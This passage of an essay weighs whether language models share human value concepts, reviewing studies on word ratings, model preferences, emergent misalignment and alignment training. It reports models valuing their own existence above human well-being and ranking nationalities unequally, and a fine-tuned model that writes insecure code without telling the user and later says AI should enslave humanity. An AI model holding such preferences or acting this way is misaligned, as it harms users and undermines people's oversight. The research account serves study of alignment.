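Fitting a new readout to moral ratings could avoid that problem, but the results would then depend on which acts were in the sample. Conwell and colleagues tested this kind of dependence for beauty by fitting a readout to one set of pictures and using it on another. When they fitted it to landscapes in one set, its predictions for landscapes in the other correlated with the ratings at about 0.45. When they fitted it to faces and used it on the other set's people, animals, objects and scenes, the average correlation was 0.055,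 compared with 0.88 when the networks predicted ratings of other faces.

A moral version could work in the same way. A readout fitted to kicks and blows might do very well on further kicks and blows but be useless for snubs. If a readout fitted only to violence also classified snubs and neglect as cruel, the network would have to contain something that unites them with violence. That would be much better evidence that the network had our concept of cruelty than a high score on one kind of act.

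### Feelings about words

Language models learn from what people have written about snubs as well as kicks. Xu and colleagues found that such models did better on non-sensory scales, including arousal and valence. The four models they tested are all now old. GPT-3.5's valence ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the average person's, although it had learned only from text.

They also compared the models with individual people, and asked whether a model resembled a person less than people resemble each other. They found no sign of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven scales with no direct link to the senses, 4 of 24 on the scales for the senses, and 2 of 20 on the scales for movement.

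The models probably did so much worse on smell and movement because people write about what pleases and upsets them in a way that reveals the feeling, but rarely mention using their hands to open a jar. The human ratings had been public for years, so a model might have seen some of them in training, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because the ratings for smell and movement were public too. The weakness may be easy to fix. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, later researchers trained models further on some of the human ratings for the senses and movement, and the models' performance improved substantially.

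The match on valence between models and people, which comes entirely from a shared source of text, is good evidence against the strong claim. But it only shows that they rate words similarly, which leaves open whether they apply those words to the same cases. A model that gives "murder" the lowest possible rating has learned how people feel about murder, but it may still disagree with them about whether smothering a baby to save the others hiding in a cellar is murder.

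Giving ratings may also be an easier test than free response. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares people's and language models' free responses to abstract concepts. No model's responses correlated with people's above 0.37, though the human data would have allowed more than 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked for ratings instead. Rating scales specify which aspects of a concept to consider, and part of having the concept is knowing that without help.

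### Preferences that models share

If language models take in human feelings from text, one might expect them to end up with similar preferences, and they apparently do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question, with the options in both orders, and worked out a utility for each event from how often the model chose it. If *μ* is an event's average utility and *σ* how much that utility varies, the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

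Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) ),

where Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For example, if *x* is one unit better than *y* on average and both have a *σ* of 1, the model chooses *x* about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. A model's preferences could be circular, for example if it preferred the parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options were circular. Preferences were also more alike among more capable models.

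This apparent convergence on value is among the models, and whether they also converged with humans is a separate question. Most people would plainly not endorse some of the values the models shared. Mazeika and colleagues report models that valued their own existence above human well-being, and models that valued people of some nationalities more than others. In the hen example, this would be as if all the networks had joined the first population while most people belonged to the second.

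The companies that make these models train them on overlapping text and then correct them in similar ways, which could explain much of the agreement. The researchers found support for this when they trained a model to match the views of a citizens' assembly and its political bias fell, including on new questions. If the structure of the world had fixed the model's preferences, a little extra training should not have changed them so easily. The study is therefore evidence of a shared source and training, not of a human value concept.

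It isn't clear that each model has a single set of preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment setting. If the same model ranked countries one way as a travel assistant and another way as a financial adviser, we would have to say which ranking we mean before asking whether it matches ours.

### Narrow training with broad effects

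Another experiment comes closer to finding a human value concept. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

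Insecure code and a wish to enslave humanity have little in common, except that people would condemn both. A learner that grouped things only by non-evaluative similarity should have become worse at writing code and otherwise stayed the same. The model seems to have grouped many kinds of bad conduct together, much as we do. The researchers also trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that model didn't become malicious. So the effect depended on what the assistant seemed to intend and not on the code itself, just as our verdict on a kick depends on what the man intended.

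Later work looked for this grouping inside the network. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a model affected by harmful training and subtracted its average internal state over good answers from its average over bad ones, which gave a single direction. Removing that direction from versions of the model trained on different harmful data eliminated much of their bad behaviour. However, all these versions came from the same original model, so the finding doesn't show that independently trained models share the direction.

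This may well be a human value concept, though a coarse one, or it might be a type of character. Fiction contains many villains who are careless about other people's safety and want to rule the world, and a model that has learned to imitate one of these traits may produce the others too. In both cases the grouping comes from human writing. Nobody has shown that a network trained only on photographs would connect one kind of wrongdoing with another.

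### Having a value and acting on it

Even a model with stable and recognisably human preferences might not act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited various models' stated preferences among outcomes, then offered them those outcomes in return for good work. Every model performed no better on any task for an outcome it had ranked highly than for one it had ranked low, or for no reward. The models may have had no reason to believe the offers, but Zhou and Ackerman are right that consistent choices between two descriptions are poor evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

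Training can narrow the gap between having moral concepts and acting on them, though apparently not through practice on the right answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes several attempts by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The models presumably already had the concepts they needed, since a short course of extra training can't teach good moral advice from scratch, and the training changed whether those concepts affected their own conduct.

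Such successes are not yet typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training can generalize broadly, though, since Betley and colleagues had found that a few thousand examples of bad code could make a model behave badly in general.
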